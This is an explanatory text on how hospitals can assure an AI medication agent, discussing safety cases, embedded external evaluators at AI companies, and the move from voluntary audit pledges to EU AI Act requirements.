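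The safety case depends on the people who write it, not on the agent's promises, and those people usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital should therefore ask someone with nothing to gain from approval to look for reasons the medication agent might be unsafe. It should also reopen the safety case whenever the vendor changes the model.

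*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside an AI company and examine its systems before and during use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can add when they have access to the records. But the companies' pledges are voluntary, and they could withdraw them. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can see everything relevant, publish unfavourable findings and keep their jobs afterwards.

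AI audits are slowly moving from voluntary commitments towards legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but no court can enforce it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, allow for human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many uses, providers may carry out this assessment themselves, but medical devices often need an outside body. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Hospitals that buy a medication agent before then can write the same demands into the contract, including access to the logs and the right to send in their own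 inspector.
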